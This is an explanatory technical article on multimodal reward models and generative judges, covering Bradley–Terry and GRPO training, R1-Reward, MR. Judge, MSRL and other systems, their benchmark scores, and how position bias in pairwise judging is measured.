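# Generative reward models that reason about multimodal responses, and position bias in pairwise judging

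## Reward models for multimodal language models

A multimodal language model is a language model that takes images, video or audio as well as text. In the common design for images, a visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small network called the projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the image and question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some systems also generate images, or documents that alternate between text and images.

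Developers first train a multimodal language model to imitate good answers to questions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) observed in *MM-RLHF* that most leading multimodal models of the time stopped there, with little further work on truthfulness or safety. Imitation alone is not enough because many requests have no single correct answer. Many different texts could describe the same photograph, and some of them will read well but mention a dog that is not in the picture. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but images are hard to verify automatically, as Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, so developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, with one marked as preferred.

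Human annotators are too slow to supply the verdicts a training run needs on answers the model has just written. Zhang, Yu and colleagues needed more than 50 annotators and two months to annotate about 120,000 pairs, and an image question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. A reward model learns from the collected pairs and then predicts which new answers people would prefer. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Reward*, describe it as "a learned proxy of human preferences".

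The preferences a reward model learns, and the standard it applies, depend on its training data. In one example, two answers explain quantum superposition, one with eigenstates and a wave function, the other with a coin spinning in mid-air. The formal answer is better if the criterion is research-level rigour, but the coin analogy is better for a reader with no technical background.

### Where the reward model enters

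Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, use one reward model in three ways. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the policy close to its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. The reward model can also be used to clean training data, where low scores identified examples with hallucinated content, empty answers, or images unrelated to the question.

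Best-of-N selection can raise accuracy substantially. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose among eight answers from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o is much stronger than the model it was judging, so some of the gain probably reflects GPT-4o's own ability to solve the questions.

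Reward model errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. A wrong verdict in best-of-N affects one answer, but in reinforcement learning the policy adapts to whatever earns a high score, so a systematic error in the reward model becomes part of the policy's behavior.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a reward model to weight preference pairs during training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and normally applies one fixed scaling factor to every pair. Their method raises that factor, up to a ceiling, for pairs whose two responses receive widely different reward scores, so that clear-cut pairs affect the policy more than doubtful ones.

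### Three designs

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to build multimodal reward models and divides them into three designs: a scalar reward head, a critique followed by a score, and a generative reward model.

A scalar reward head is the oldest of these and takes the least compute. The last layer of a language model normally turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. The developer replaces that layer with a small one that outputs a single number, the score r for this answer to this prompt. Zang and colleagues, for instance, average the internal states over all tokens and feed the average to the head. They freeze the visual encoder and projector, which already connect pictures to words, and train only the language model and the head.

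The training signal comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that people prefer one answer to another as a function of the difference between their scores:

P(preferred answer wins) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the rejected one. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the model assigns it a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected answer scores 1 point higher, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The loss is also steeper there, so training adjusts the scores more for misordered pairs than for correctly ranked ones.

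The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning alone, and scores for different prompts need not be comparable. Zang and colleagues did find that average scores varied between kinds of task. The loss also doesn't depend on why people preferred an answer. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be long, the head can learn to reward length, so Zang and colleagues dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the other.

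A score alone doesn't explain the judgment behind it, and training on labels alone discards any reasons the annotators wrote down. The critique-then-score model of Zhang, Yu and colleagues is meant to use those reasons. It keeps the layer that produces text and adds a scoring head beside it. The model first writes a critique of the answer, and the head then computes a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The training loss is the sum of a next-token loss on reference critiques and a Bradley–Terry loss on the scores.

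The annotators' comments were accurate but terse, and training on them directly brought no significant improvement, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions to add no new claims. The scoring head is trained on these expanded critiques, but in use it has only the critiques that the model writes itself. A weak critique therefore makes the score less reliable, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues name this dependence as the main weakness of the design.

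A generative reward model gives its verdict as text instead of using a scoring head. A developer can prompt an ordinary multimodal model with a question, an image and two answers, ask which answer is better, and read the verdict at the end of the output. Training on preference data can then improve the model's judgments. The output may be a single digit, or a rationale followed by a verdict, as in R1-Reward, a judge trained to reason before it chooses. The rationale shows readers the stated reasons for the verdict, but it takes extra computation because the model must generate every token of it.

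### One answer, two or many

Reward models differ in how they express a verdict and in how many answers they see at once. These two choices are easy to confuse because scalar heads usually score one answer at a time while generative judges usually compare two. But a generative judge can also read a single answer and write "7 out of 10". Li and colleagues tested two versions of the generative judge LLaVA-Critic, one that scores answers singly and one that compares pairs. The single-answer version did better overall (52.9% of pairs correct against 47.4%), with its clearest lead on hallucinated detail, while the pairwise version was stronger on reasoning problems. These results come from one model family on one hard benchmark, so they show little more than that side-by-side comparison is not always better.

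A third option is to show the model all the candidates together. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that processes N answers in a single pass and learns to pick the best by comparing them directly. The paper also describes image and video benchmarks that contain full rankings, while most others contain only pairs.

Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, can arise only when several answers share a prompt. A scalar head that scores each answer separately avoids this bias because the order in which answers are scored does not affect their scores. The critique-then-score model above avoids it for the same reason. Both kinds of model can still favour long or confident answers.

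Swapping the order of two answers changes the input to a pairwise judge. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model uses the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee the same choice in both orders. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) treats a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped as a sign that the judge is unsure of the case. The usual measure of this inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same slot in both orders. The number of possible orders grows with the number of answers in the prompt, from 2 for two answers to 24 for four.

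### GRPO

Much of the recent work on reasoning judges relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that Shao and colleagues published in 2024. Its older relative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. Zang and colleagues trained their policy this way. GRPO does without the critic. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers, a reward function scores them all, and the group's own mean serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer i, which sets how strongly the update pushes its tokens up or down, is

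A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers earn rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty usually discourages drift from the starting model. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

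Subtracting the mean suits Bradley–Terry scores, which have no natural zero. It also requires a number for each answer, but a pairwise judge only picks a winner. GRPO can also train the judge. The group then consists of several rationales, each with a verdict, for one preference pair, and the reward can simply be 1 if the verdict picks the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise.

### The four benchmarks

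Researchers test reward models on preference pairs with known labels and count how often the model's choice matches the label. Four such datasets appear repeatedly in work on multimodal judges.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Contents | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | 183 general, 749 hallucination, 318 reasoning | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, short visual questions | 50% |
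| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | image, video and safety prompts with ranked answers | 50% per pair, lower for whole rankings |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | 1,000 each of image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, visual reasoning | 50% |

Each item in VL-RewardBench has an image, a question and two written answers, which often differ only in that one mentions something not in the image. To make the general and hallucination pairs difficult, Li and colleagues had four small models judge each candidate pair three times and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. Human checkers then removed bad labels and ambiguous cases. Judges can therefore score well below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scores 19.1% on the hallucination pairs and 51.1% on the reasoning pairs, which were not filtered this way. Randomly sampled pairs with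 the same mix of tasks are far easier, and Google's Gemini models score above 95% on them. Because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the set, many papers also report a macro average, which weights the three categories equally. The original protocol takes a majority vote over five runs with the answers in random order.

A sample item in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) pairs a photograph of a traffic light with the question of how many directions a car stopped there could take when the light turns green. The preferred answer is three, based on the arrow sign between the signals, and the rejected answer is two. For the knowledge and mathematics items, both answers come from the same model, so their style reveals little about which is preferred, and experts removed correct answers with faulty reasoning. The order of the two answers is random but fixed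 in advance. The 500 items on hateful memes were left out of the public release because of a licence, so later papers, such as that of Jwa and colleagues, use 4,711 items.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is a small sample from the MM-RLHF dataset. Each prompt comes with several answers that annotators ranked, and the rankings yield 170 pairs. Besides accuracy per pair, Zhang, Yu and colleagues report ACC+, the share of prompts for which the model orders every pair correctly. For a prompt with three ranked answers, guessing each of the three pairs independently gets them all right one time in eight, and ranking the answers at random does so one time in six. With only 170 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% sampling error of about six points either way, which is larger than many reported differences between models.

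Multimodal RewardBench 2 extends the task to responses that include images. An item might contain an editing instruction, the source photograph and two edited versions. Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which nine automatic judges almost all agreed, then kept only the remaining pairs on which human annotators clearly favoured one response. In the visual reasoning part, the rejected response either gives a wrong answer or reaches the correct one with seriously faulty reasoning. Every judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count towards its accuracy. A judge that always picks the first response is therefore right once per pair and scores 50%, which is chance level.

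## Training a judge to reason before it chooses

Each preference pair has a human label marking the better response, so a program can check a judge's verdict much as it checks the answer to a mathematics problem. The judge writes a comparison of the two responses and ends with "1" or "2", and the output receives a reward if that number matches the label. Reinforcement learning then makes every token of a rewarded output more likely, including those in the comparison.

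Earlier judges such as LLaVA-Critic (2024) learned by supervised imitation, which requires a written evaluation for every example and trains the judge to resemble that evaluation whether or not its reasoning is good. Reinforcement learning needs only a label for the better response, and any line of reasoning that ends in the right verdict can earn the reward. But with only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time, so about half of all worthless rationales earn the full reward.

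### R1-Reward

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the open 7-billion-parameter multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on roughly 200,000 preference pairs. A little over half come from the human-annotated MM-RLHF data and the rest from four other public collections. The prompt asks for a side-by-side comparison and forbids ties. The better answer comes first in half of the training pairs, so always choosing the same position is no better than guessing.

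Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model gave poor and unstable results, because general multimodal training doesn't teach a model to judge. The researchers therefore began with a supervised stage to teach the task and the output format. They gave GPT-4o the same prompt for every pair, with up to three attempts to match the human label, then trained the base model on the resulting rationales in one pass. This stage took about eight hours on four Nvidia H800 processors.

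The researchers also used the number of attempts to measure difficulty. For reinforcement learning, they kept only pairs on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or failed all three. The judge learns little from easy pairs once it gets them right every time. But GPT-4o can also fail on a pair because the label is wrong, so annotation errors probably make up a larger share of the hard pairs than of the whole dataset. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, where a model almost always picks its most likely next token, so repeated attempts differ little. The count may therefore mostly separate pairs that GPT-4o judges correctly on the first attempt from pairs it never judges correctly.

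In one sample output, the trained judge compares two answers to a question about a table of zoo visits. The table shows 14 club members who made no trips and 5 who made one, and the question is how many went fewer than two times. Both answers give 19. The judge at first counts only the members with no trips, then rereads the question and arrives at 19. Because both totals are correct, it decides on presentation alone and picks the second answer for its more detailed explanation.

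### StableReinforce

For the reinforcement learning stage, Zhang, Lu and colleagues started from Reinforce++, a method related to GRPO that normalises advantages over a whole batch of outputs instead of over the group sampled for one prompt. Training with the unmodified algorithm collapsed at around step 150, when the loss became undefined and the judge produced garbled text up to its maximum length. The researchers traced the instability to the probability ratio and the normalisation of advantages, changed both, and called the result StableReinforce.

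PPO and its relatives compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that sampled it:

ratio = exp(log p_new − log p_old)

loss = −min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage, and ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose a token's log-probability has risen from −10 to −0.1. The ratio is then exp(9.9), or about 19,930. If ε is 0.2 and A is +1, the minimum is the clipped term and the loss is −1.2. If A is −1, the minimum is the unclipped term and the loss is about 19,930. Clipping therefore doesn't limit the loss when a token from a bad output has become much more likely. Large ratios are more common when developers update several times on one batch and drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model. R1-Reward's training sets that penalty to zero.

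StableReinforce limits the difference in log-probabilities before taking the exponential, which keeps the ratio between 0.001 and 1,000. This step, which the paper calls pre-clipping, prevents numerical overflow and also affects the gradient. In the example, the ratio becomes exactly 1,000, a constant that no longer depends on the model's parameters, so the token contributes no gradient to the update.

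Normalisation causes trouble late in training, when most verdicts are right. Take a batch of 256 outputs with 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation is 0.062. Each correct output gets an advantage of about +0.06, while the wrong one gets

(0 − 0.996) / 0.062 ≈ −16

That one output then has about 255 times as much weight in the model's update as any other. In general, a lone failure among n outputs gets an advantage of −√(n − 1). In a GRPO group of eight, this is only −2.6, so the problem mainly affects methods that normalise over large batches.

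The 3-sigma filter sets every advantage beyond ±3 to zero. In the example, it keeps the 255 correct outputs and removes the wrong one, which prevents the extreme update but also discards the only mistake in the batch. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the filter discards every wrong verdict once wrong verdicts make up less than a tenth of the batch. R1-Reward's actual rewards take more than two values, so its threshold differs somewhat. Training on hard pairs also makes batches with so few wrong verdicts rarer.

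Dr. GRPO, another variant, avoids the extreme value by not dividing by the standard deviation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues object that outliers can then dominate when rewards vary widely. That seems a small danger here, because R1-Reward's rewards range only from 0 to 2.

### Rewarding agreement between rationale and verdict

During training, the researchers often saw the judge write a rationale that concluded response 2 was better, then give the verdict "1". If the label was 1, the reward reinforced the whole output, including the mismatch. They warn that a judge trained this way could come to treat its rationale as irrelevant and fill it with repetition or noise. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes the same problem in multimodal models that answer questions with checkable answers, where a correct final answer earns the reward even if the reasoning doesn't support it.

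R1-Reward adds a referee, an unmodified copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which checks whether the verdict follows from the rationale. The full reward is

Reward = Result × (1 + 0.5 × Agreement) + 0.5 × Format

Result is 1 if the verdict matches the human label, Agreement is 1 if the referee finds that the rationale and verdict match, and Format is 1 if the output has the required structure. The table compares the reward for correctly formatted outputs with the plain sum of the three terms.

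| Output | R1-Reward's formula | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, rationale supports it | 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct verdict, rationale supports the other answer | 1 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong verdict, rationale supports it | 0 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong verdict, rationale supports the other answer | 0 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the scores were added, a judge could earn half a point for arguing consistently for the wrong answer. Multiplying them removes that incentive, because agreement counts only when the verdict is right.

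The formula still rewards a correct verdict far more than a coherent one. If four outputs receive rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.125, so the 1.5 output, which has the mismatched rationale, still has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Such an output falls below the mean only when most of the others are both correct and coherent. The agreement term therefore discourages incoherence most strongly on pairs the judge already handles well.

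Evidence for the term itself is limited. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that removing it led to heavy hallucination with every algorithm they tried and made stable evaluation difficult, but they give no benchmark score for that comparison.

Other researchers check the reasoning with models that need less compute. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), which trains a model to recognise harmful combinations of image and text, uses a text model with 4 billion parameters that is not given the image. This model scores the rationale from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: whether the inference ties a specific visual element to a specific piece of text, whether each step rests on evidence already stated in the rationale, and whether the verdict follows. As in R1-Reward, these scores count only if the verdict is correct. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*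 (2025) works with text alone and uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one passage implies another. The reward depends on how strongly the reasoning implies the trained model's decision to answer or refuse.

A model can be fairly accurate at checking whether an answer matches the reasoning given for it. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports that, in a manual review of 100 outputs, its model-based checker caught over 85% of mismatches, and over 90% of those it flagged were real. A 7B checker such as R1-Reward's may do worse. Even a perfect checker would test only whether the verdict follows from the written reasoning, which can be coherent but rely on a detail that isn't in the image. It also wouldn't test whether the judge prefers the same response when the order is swapped, which *MJ1* (2026) rewards separately.

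### R1-Reward's scores

The next table compares R1-Reward with the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. The last column shows results from a majority vote over 15 sampled outputs for each pair.

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | R1-Reward, one output | R1-Reward, vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, macro average | 70.0% (InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward) | 71.4% | 76.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 82.2% | 83.3% |
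| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, per pair | 82.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 80.6% | 86.5% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, ACC+ | 65.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 54.4% | 67.4% |

R1-Reward's clearest gain is on Multimodal RewardBench, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues say overlaps little with the training data. The abstract reports this gain as 14.3%, a relative figure equivalent to 10.3 percentage points. The abstract's 8.4% gain on VL-RewardBench is also relative and refers to overall accuracy, which the paper reports as 71.9% for R1-Reward. However, weighting the three category scores by their number of pairs gives about 77%. The macro average is safer to use because it matches the category scores, and on that measure R1-Reward leads the earlier scalar model by only 1.4 points.

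With a single output, R1-Reward judges individual pairs on MM-RLHF-RewardBench slightly less accurately than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it is much less likely to order every pair for a prompt correctly. Its training set includes the MM-RLHF data that the benchmark comes from, which should, if anything, give it an advantage.

Voting helps because sampled rationales differ. If a judge is right about a pair 60% of the time and its samples are independent, a majority vote of 15 samples is right about 79% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, voting lowers that to about 21%. Voting amplifies the judge's tendency on each pair, so it would not remove a consistent preference for one slot. Among VL-RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs show the largest gain, from 64.8% to 73.7%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few samples, and the score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench already reaches 85.3%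 with five.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also count how often at least one of the 15 samples is correct. The share approaches 100%, which they take as a sign that the judge has the potential to classify every pair correctly. But with only two possible verdicts, 15 coin flips would include the right one more than 99.99% of the time, so this result is almost no evidence of the judge's ability.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show that reinforcement learning helps most on hallucination pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the judge scores 72.3% on these pairs after the supervised stage alone and 85.7% after full training, while general and reasoning pairs improve by only 4 to 5 points. Removing either of the two stabilising changes, the 3-sigma filter or pre-clipping, lowers accuracy on hallucination pairs to about 77.5%, which is still about 5 points above the supervised stage.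 The other categories lose between 0.4 and 3.6 points.

### UnifiedReward-Think

R1-Reward compares written answers. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces UnifiedReward-Think, which also compares generated images and videos. This judge writes out step-by-step reasoning, or a "chain of thought", about several aspects of quality before it gives a verdict.

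Training has three stages. The researchers first collect GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of image-generation pairs and train the model to imitate it, which teaches the structure of a rationale. The model then judges a large set of pairs covering both understanding and generation. The researchers keep the outputs whose verdicts match the labels and use them for further supervised training, a method called rejection sampling. In the final stage, they train the model with GRPO on the pairs it got wrong.

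The last stage resembles R1-Reward's selection of hard pairs, except that UnifiedReward-Think is trained on pairs it failed on itself, whereas R1-Reward uses pairs that GPT-4o failed on. This difference is useful because a pair that is easy for GPT-4o can still be hard for a 7B model.

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares UnifiedReward-Think with UnifiedReward, an earlier judge of the same size. UnifiedReward-Think scores higher on VL-RewardBench's macro average (72.2% against 70.8%) and on Multimodal RewardBench (72.5% against 62.1%). It also averages 79.1% against 75.0% over four tests of image generation, video understanding and video generation, with the largest difference in video understanding (81.0% against 72.6%). Its additional training could account for part of these gains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a rationale. The researchers also expected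 reasoning practice to improve the verdicts the model gives without a written rationale.

### MR. Judge

R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think both depend on existing preference labels, while *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) creates its own from the kind of question-and-answer data used for supervised training. It treats the original answer as the best one and prompts a multimodal model to write worse but plausible versions, each with one of four kinds of error: a misreading of the image, missing information, faulty reasoning or a false fact. The original answer need not be perfect, as long as the altered versions are worse.

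The judge then answers a multiple-choice question by picking the best of two to four candidates, which appear in random order. More options make the reward more informative. A random guess is right a quarter of the time with four candidates, compared with half the time with two, so fewer bad rationales earn a reward by luck.

The paper gives two sizes for its dataset. The introduction gives about 3,000 examples for supervised training and 5,000 for reinforcement learning, while the experimental section gives 31,703 and 52,080, drawn from about 100,000 original questions.

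For the supervised stage, Pi and colleagues wanted longer reasoning than multimodal models of the time could reliably produce. They had a multimodal model describe each image and passed the description to a text-only reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Since descriptions leave out details, they also put a hint at the correct answer in the prompt. Another model then removed all mention of the hint and changed phrases such as "the image description" to "the image". The resulting rationales therefore justify a conclusion that the reasoning model was given in advance. The judge doesn't have to find the better answer on its own until reinforcement learning begins.

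That stage uses GRPO with five outputs per question and a reward of 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format. At first it brought little improvement, because some outputs repeated themselves or never ended. Pi and colleagues then gave zero reward to any output longer than 1,024 tokens, and both parts of the reward then rose steadily.

The 7B judge, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 75.5% overall on VL-RewardBench, compared with 47.5% for the base model and 65.8% for GPT-4o. Supervised training alone gives 70.3% and reinforcement learning alone gives 72.7%, so either one provides most of the improvement, and combining them adds a few points. A majority vote over ten outputs raises the score to 79.5%.

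Accuracy rises from 48.2% to 83.2% on hallucination pairs but only from 51.9% to 61.4% on reasoning pairs, and the training data may explain some of this difference. Adding an invented object to an otherwise correct answer is easy, and the result closely resembles the benchmark's hallucination pairs. A convincing error in a long calculation is harder to produce. Synthetic errors could also carry traces of the model that generated them, and the judge could learn to detect those traces instead of the errors. The benchmark scores suggest that the judge learned more than this, since most benchmark pairs come from ordinary model outputs.

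The judge also helps choose among new answers. On MM-Vet, a test with free-form answers about images, Pi and colleagues sampled four answers per question from each of six models and let the 7B judge choose. Total scores rose by 3.8 to 7.7 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge's own base model, the score rose from 64.0 to 67.8.

### MSRL

Text-only preference data is far more plentiful than labelled pairs with images. Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning (MSRL) first trains a judge to compare text, then transfers that skill to images and video. Wang and colleagues tested it on InternVL3.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

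Training begins with supervised learning on 40,000 text preferences with written rationales, followed by GRPO on 400,000 text pairs. The GRPO dataset also includes synthetic rationales, but the researchers use only the labels because they found that large-scale imitation of rationales generalised less well. The visual encoder and projector stay frozen because the training data contains no images.

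The next stage uses about 20,000 multimodal pairs, with GPT-5 captions replacing the images and videos. The judge still reads only text, but its tasks are now multimodal, such as deciding which of two described pictures better fits a prompt. It also receives a reward of 0.2 for correctly naming the type of task before starting its comparison. To keep the judge from losing what it learned earlier, the researchers mix in one text pair from the earlier training for every five new pairs. In the supplement to *MSRL*, the scores for five mixing ratios lie within two points of each other and follow no clear trend.

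A distillation step then replaces the caption with the image as input. The caption-trained judge writes several rationales for a pair, and the most common verdict serves as the label. The researchers discard rationales with a different verdict or a faulty format, then keep the one in which the judge is most confident. They train the model to produce the caption and this rationale from the image. This step needs no human labels, but if most of the rationales are wrong, the model learns the wrong verdict.

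Training ends with GRPO on about 20,000 pairs that include the actual images and videos. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same multimodal pairs to train a generative judge that names the winner without a rationale. With the 8B model, MSRL raises the VL-RewardBench macro average from 66.6% to 75.9% and the Multimodal RewardBench average from 76.2% to 80.5%. On videos from GenAI-Bench, a collection of human preferences about generated images and videos, accuracy rises from 68.3% to 81.4%.

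The ablations on VL-RewardBench attribute most of the gain to text:

| Training of the 8B judge | Macro average |
|---|---|
| Verdict only, no rationale | 66.6% |
| MSRL without the text stage | 68.8% |
| MSRL without reinforcement learning on images and video | 72.6% |
| MSRL without distillation | 73.4% |
| MSRL without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3% |
| Full MSRL | 75.9% |

Without the text stage, the remaining training improves on the verdict-only judge by only 2.2 points. Removing that stage also removes the supervised rationales, so the 7.1-point loss isn't due only to the missing reinforcement learning on text. Still, a judge with no reinforcement learning on real images reaches 72.6%, which suggests that much of the skill of comparing answers transfers from text.

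In a sample rationale from the supplement, the judge reaches the correct verdict but contradicts itself along the way. The question is what protects a building from the people outside, and both answers name a barrier. The judge criticises answer A for speculating about construction work, then prefers it for "avoiding unnecessary assumptions". It faults answer B for calling the building historic, although its own caption describes a "historic multi-story building". The rationale's conclusion and the verdict both favour A, so checking that they agree would not reveal these contradictions.

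The *MSRL* paper's comparison with other judges contains an error that affects the ranking. The paper lists R1-Reward at 58.8% on the general and reasoning parts of Multimodal RewardBench, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues reported between 74.0% and 83.1% on each of the four categories in those parts. With their figures, R1-Reward's average, calculated as in the *MSRL* paper, would be about 85%, above MSRL's 80.5%.

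VL-RewardBench gives a different order:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR. Judge 7B | 68.7% | 83.2% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| R1-Reward 7B | 63.8% | 85.7% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| UnifiedReward-Think 7B | 77.9% | 72.7% | 66.0% | 72.2% |
| MSRL 8B | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, prompted | 54.6% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 73.4% |

Pi and colleagues warn that an outdated scoring script mixed up parts of the general and hallucination categories, so scores in those two columns may not be comparable across papers. The reasoning column is unaffected, and there Gemini-3-Pro, a general model that Wang and colleagues only prompted to judge, leads MSRL by 12.5 points. It also averages 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench. To judge a solution to a hard problem, a model often has to solve the problem itself, and practice at comparing answers can make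 up for only part of a small model's weakness at solving problems.

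## What position bias is and how to measure it

A pairwise judge's score on a benchmark depends partly on whether the better answer comes first or second. Suppose a judge repeatedly compares two answers, X and Y, to a question about a photograph. It picks X in 82% of runs when X comes first and 62% when Y does. The photograph, question and answers stay the same, so the 20-point difference comes from the order.

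A judge has position bias on a pair if exchanging the two answers, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, alters the probability that it prefers a given answer. For this pair:

p₁ = probability of picking X when X comes first = 0.82

p₂ = probability of picking X when X comes second = 0.62

position bias = p₁ − p₂ = 0.20

A positive value means the judge favours the first slot, and a negative value means it favours the second. Tracking Y instead of X gives the same result (0.38 − 0.18). An unbiased judge has a value of zero on every pair, which matches the condition in *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) that the verdict should not depend on the order of the answers.

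### Noise, wrong preferences and ties

Random variation also changes verdicts. A judge that samples its output can pick X on one run and Y on the next from the same prompt, even if p₁ and p₂ are equal. A judge with no random variation can still be as biased as possible. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always picks the first slot agrees with itself on every rerun. Two of the judges they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but chose one slot more than 60% of the time.

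A judge can also prefer the wrong answer consistently. If it picks a long answer that mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, and does so in both orders, the error has nothing to do with position and a swap test can't detect it. If the verdict changes when the answers are swapped, the judge must be wrong in at least one order, unless the answers are equally good. The test can therefore reveal some errors without human labels.

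When two answers are equally good, the correct verdict is a tie. Many prompts don't allow ties, so the judge has to pick a winner without a reason to prefer either answer. An unbiased judge would then pick the first and second slots equally often. If it judged the pair once in each order and the two verdicts were independent, it would pick the same slot both times in half of cases by chance. A judge that picks the first slot nearly every time is choosing by position.

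### A simple model of a flip

The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. A simple model of a pairwise judge is

log-odds of choosing the first answer = d + b

Here d is how much better the judge rates the first answer than the second, and b is a fixed offset towards the first slot. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of d but does not change b. The next table uses b = 0.5 and two pairs in which the judge rates X as better.

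| Perceived gap in favour of X | X first | Y first | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, picks X 82% of the time | −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5, picks X 62% of the time | X in both orders |
| 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, picks X 69% of the time | −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, picks X 45% of the time | X, then Y |

If the judge always gives its more likely verdict, swapping the answers changes its verdict only on the second pair. Position shifts the probabilities by a similar amount in both pairs (20 and 24 points), but only the second pair's probability crosses 50%. In general, a verdict flips when the gap the judge perceives between the answers is smaller than the offset, so flips are concentrated among answers it finds close in quality.

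*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent model and proves that judging a pair in both orders separates preference from position bias. The log-odds in favour of X are d + b when X comes first and d − b when it comes second. Half their sum is d, the preference, and half their difference is b, the position bias. For the first pair, these are (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1 and (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. With only one order, the 1.5 could come from a strong preference and no bias, or from no preference and a strong bias. If a judge outputs only a verdict, its log-odds aren't available, so researchers estimate b from many pairs judged in both orders.

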